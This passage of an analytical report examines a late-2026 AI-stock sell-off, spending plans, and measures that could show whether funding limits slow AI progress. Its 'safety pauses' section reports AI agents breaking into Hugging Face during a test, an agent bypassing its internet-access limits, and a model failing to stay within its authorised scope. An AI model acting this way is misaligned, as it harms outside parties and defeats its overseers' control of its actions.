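| Philadelphia chip index | more than 43% |
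| Micron | about 48% |
| Oracle | more than 60% |
| Nebius | 63% |
| CoreWeave | about 74% |
| IREN | 79% |

CNA gives the figures for Broadcom and the chip index, and Cabot Wealth gives those for the individual companies below them. Cabot Wealth picked the hardest-hit shares it could find, so its figures show the worst cases rather than a typical AI company.

Lenders also became more cautious. The yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 reached almost 18% on 25 November. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets at the current price, so it rises when the price falls. For example, a bond that pays $9 a year and repays $100 after five years is worth about $72 to a buyer who wants 18%. The cost of insuring the debts of CoreWeave, Oracle, SpaceX and Alphabet also hit record highs, according to Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*.

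That day was the low point so far. According to The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026), the Nasdaq-100 fell to just under 25,000, more than 20% below its October high of 31,361, before closing at 26,047. Anthropic's shares recovered much more strongly. By 3 December they were 45% above the offer price, according to Hindustan Times, or about $120. They had risen 63% in eight days, and no new accounts or models from Anthropic could explain a rise that large.

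On 4 December chip shares fell again after the reports about Nvidia's late filing and OpenAI's revenue. The American markets regulator was already looking into possible accounting problems at Nvidia, according to Deutscher. CoreWeave fell 12%, and Nebius and IREN fell 11% each, but Anthropic rose 4%. Investors had begun to treat Anthropic, whose sales were growing fast, differently from the companies that borrow to build for its rival OpenAI.

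### Models and spending during the same weeks

Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, between the Nasdaq's two worst days, and set the ECI record of 174. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the new model scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. The figure is OpenAI's own, and early users were less impressed.

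Developers had started work on these models long before the sell-off. GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data holds little or nothing, is 18 May 2026, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). That is nearly five months before the market peaked. Reinforcement learning may have continued into the autumn, but it would have run on chips that OpenAI or its suppliers had ordered even earlier.

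Two months is also too short to detect even a large slowdown in the ECI. At 14 points a year, the record should rise by about 2.3 points between 6 October and 4 December. If progress had slowed by half on the day of the peak, the record would now be about 1.1 points below trend, but record-setting models routinely differ from the trend by up to 2.2 points. Fable 5.2 shows that progress didn't stop, but not that the market fall had no effect, since even a severe funding cut would have left these releases nearly unchanged.

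Spending plans are a better early sign, and most went up. At the end of October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, expected to invest a combined total of up to $828 billion in 2026. The first four had spent $207 billion in the third quarter and planned to spend $232 billion in the fourth. Analysts' forecasts of the largest companies' capital spending in 2026 had risen from $520 billion in January to $781 billion, and forecasts for 2028 had doubled, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *AI stock sell-off* (2026).

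CoreWeave expanded too. It raised the lower end of its 2026 spending forecast to $37 billion and left the upper end at $39 billion, according to TechCentral.ie's *CoreWeave raises 2026 revenue forecast amid growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026). Its order backlog grew from $104 billion to $132.5 billion in three months, and its chief executive, Mike Intrator, said it would receive $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed CoreWeave targets 2028 profitability as AI demand surges*. CoreWeave says demand is about ten times its available capacity, but customers may have asked several suppliers for the same chips, so the true excess is probably smaller.

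These plans all date from 10 November or earlier, before Huang's departure and the worst falls in late November. The large companies will next update theirs in late January and February 2027. A few signs point the other way. Microsoft trimmed its spending forecast for 2026, though it expects faster growth next year. SoftBank wrote off $3.7 billion of non-refundable payments for equipment to power American data centres, according to The Standard's *CoreWeave sparks AI cloud stock rally, lifts Nvidia*.

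Lower share prices have also made the existing plans more expensive. Alphabet wants to raise $85 billion by issuing shares, and Meta $95 billion. On 25 November Alphabet's share price was about 35% below its mid-year level, so it would have to issue about 1.5 times as many shares (1/0.65) to raise the same money. Current shareholders would give up more of the company for each data centre, so they have more reason to ask for fewer data centres.

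### Other reasons for the fall

AI spending was only one of investors' worries. American consumer prices rose 3.8% in the year to October on the Federal Reserve's preferred measure, and the White House proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners. Investors stopped hoping for interest rate cuts and began to prepare for a rise.

A rise in interest rates could produce some of the gap between AI shares and the rest of the market even if nobody changed their mind about AI. By the dividend formula used earlier, if higher rates raise the return investors require from 8% to 8.5%, a share whose dividends grow 4% a year loses 11% of its value. One whose dividends grow 6% a year loses 20%, because more of its value comes from dividends in the distant future.

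Interest rates don't explain the whole pattern. The extra interest that data-centre projects and neoclouds pay over safe bonds, which excludes the general level of rates, rose sharply. For chipmakers it rose by only 0.30 percentage points, according to Head Topics. Many shares outside AI did well in the same weeks. The discount chain Dollar Tree reached its highest close of the year on 9 November, and the clothing company Abercrombie & Fitch rose 24% on 24 November. Investors evidently had particular doubts about companies that borrow to build data centres.

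Shares sometimes fell despite good results. The server makers Dell and HPE raised their forecasts in late November, and their shares fell anyway. Hargreaves Lansdown describes the same pattern among the biggest spenders. Their average expected earnings rose over the year from $16.50 to $20.20 a share, but the price investors paid fell from 27 times those earnings to 21 times. The average share price therefore fell about 5% even though expected profits rose 22%. Hargreaves Lansdown, which sells investments, thinks investors are too gloomy. Storm would say the forecasts are too high, and prices alone can't show which of them is right.

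Nvidia's leadership crisis had little to do with AI's prospects. Huang resigned over a scandal in his private life that also raised security concerns, and his return briefly lifted the whole sector. The accounting inquiry could matter more. Regulators have not found so far that Nvidia overstated its sales, but if they did, that would support people who doubt that demand for chips is real.

The effect of the elections is harder to separate from the effect of money, because elections could lower share prices and slow construction at the same time. Mint's *Musk warns delay in data center buildout could leave AI companies short* (2026) reports that the research firm Wood Mackenzie counted moratorium actions against 400 data centres since January, compared with 45 in the previous three years combined. It also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that 35–50% of planned AI data-centre capacity faces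 delays or opposition, mainly because of the power grid, equipment, local politics and labour rather than a lack of capital. If voters caused share prices to fall and compute growth to slow later, in 2028, an analyst who looked only at the dates might wrongly conclude that investors had caused the slowdown.

Export rules create a similar problem. In November the United States began to require licences for sales of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Banks then delayed or reconsidered loans to data centres that serve Chinese companies, including a $6.6 billion loan, according to The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs*. The banks were responding to legal risk, but in lending totals this would look like a loss of confidence.

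Political delays can also leave companies short of money. Elon Musk warned that a gap of a few months between paying for computing power and having it work reliably would cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars in extra working capital. He runs one of the companies that would have to raise that money, so he knows the problem well, but he also has an interest in easier permits. On a one-gigawatt site that costs $47 billion, a six-month delay at 8.5% interest adds about $2 billion before the site earns any revenue.

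### The safety pauses of 2026

Developers also slowed some of their training for reasons unrelated to money. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber-security test. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

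On 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run bypassed the limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters.

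Short pauses barely affect capability scores. If all progress stopped for two weeks, the ECI record would be about half a point lower than otherwise. A six-month halt would lower it by seven points, and someone who didn't know about the halt could easily mistake its effect for that of a market crash. The September pause is especially hard to separate from the sell-off because it began about two weeks before the Nasdaq's peak, so any models it delayed would have come out during the sell-off or soon after.

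The pauses may have contributed to the sell-off. OpenAI's run rate stayed flat in October and November, when GPT-6.1 should have been on sale, so the weak launch of GPT-6.2 may be only part of the reason. If the lack of GPT-6.1 reduced OpenAI's sales, then a safety decision weakened its revenue, which helped push down shares in CoreWeave and Nvidia on 4 December.

More deliberate slowing may follow. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei published a second essay in early December on how to pace frontier development, with five elements he thinks AI legislation needs. If Congress passed such a law, it could slow progress while investors were still willing to fund more.

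### Readings that would separate the views

Five measures should help distinguish the three views over the next two years. The thresholds are rough judgements, except for 1.5-fold growth in new capacity, which is about what flat spending would buy.

| Measure | Latest reading | Measured inputs | Bubble | Boom pays for real technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion planned for 2026 | Rises strongly, mostly out of operating cash | Falls by a third or more | Levels off or falls until revenue catches up |
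| New computing capacity sold | Grows 2.5-fold a year | Grows at least twofold a year | Shrinks | Grows 1.5-fold a year or less |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | About $27 billion a quarter | Doubles each year and pays for new compute | Falls | Grows, but both still need investors |
| ECI record | Rises 14 points a year | Stays near 14 | Drops well below 14 while compute still grows | Drops below 14 some time after compute slows |
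| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Falls 0.04 a year on average | Keeps falling as training compute grows | Stops falling despite more training compute | Falls more slowly after training compute slows |

Spending plans will change first. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027. If the large companies confirm plans of that size in February, the sell-off will have had little effect on orders. If they cut their plans, capability scores would change last, because models are finished long after orders are placed.

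The order of events can therefore help show whether a lack of money caused a slowdown. If it did, orders should weaken first, then deliveries, then loss and scores. If scores flattened in 2027 while chip deliveries were still growing 2.5-fold a year, a lack of money could not be the main reason. Possible explanations would include Storm's wall, a shortage of data, or a long safety pause. Outsiders could tell which it was only if developers announced their pauses.

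The rent for existing chips would give another early warning. At the usual pace of chip improvement, the same computing power should become about a third cheaper each year. A much faster fall in rents would suggest that companies had built more capacity than customers want. Analysts led by Madison Rezaei, quoted in The Standard, praised CoreWeave's results but expect it to be "among the first and hardest hit" when the computing shortage ends. If rents held up while CoreWeave struggled to borrow, the problem would be its debts rather than weak demand.

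Comparing companies can help separate causes that are mixed together in the overall totals. Google can pay for much of its AI work from advertising and cloud services, while OpenAI needs outside investors. If funding matters, OpenAI's models should fall behind Google's some time after investors become reluctant, even though both companies face the same inflation and power grid. Limits on construction should instead hold back both rich and poor companies in the states that adopt them, and have little effect on sites elsewhere. Two companies are a small sample, and a single good or bad training run could change which one is ahead.

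If growth in compute halved and the ECI still rose 14 points a year for at least two years, that would count against both Storm and the view that a boom pays for progress. It would mean that better methods, or AI systems that do research, had made up for the slower growth in compute. To confirm this, researchers would need to know how much compute went into each new model, which most leading developers don't publish.
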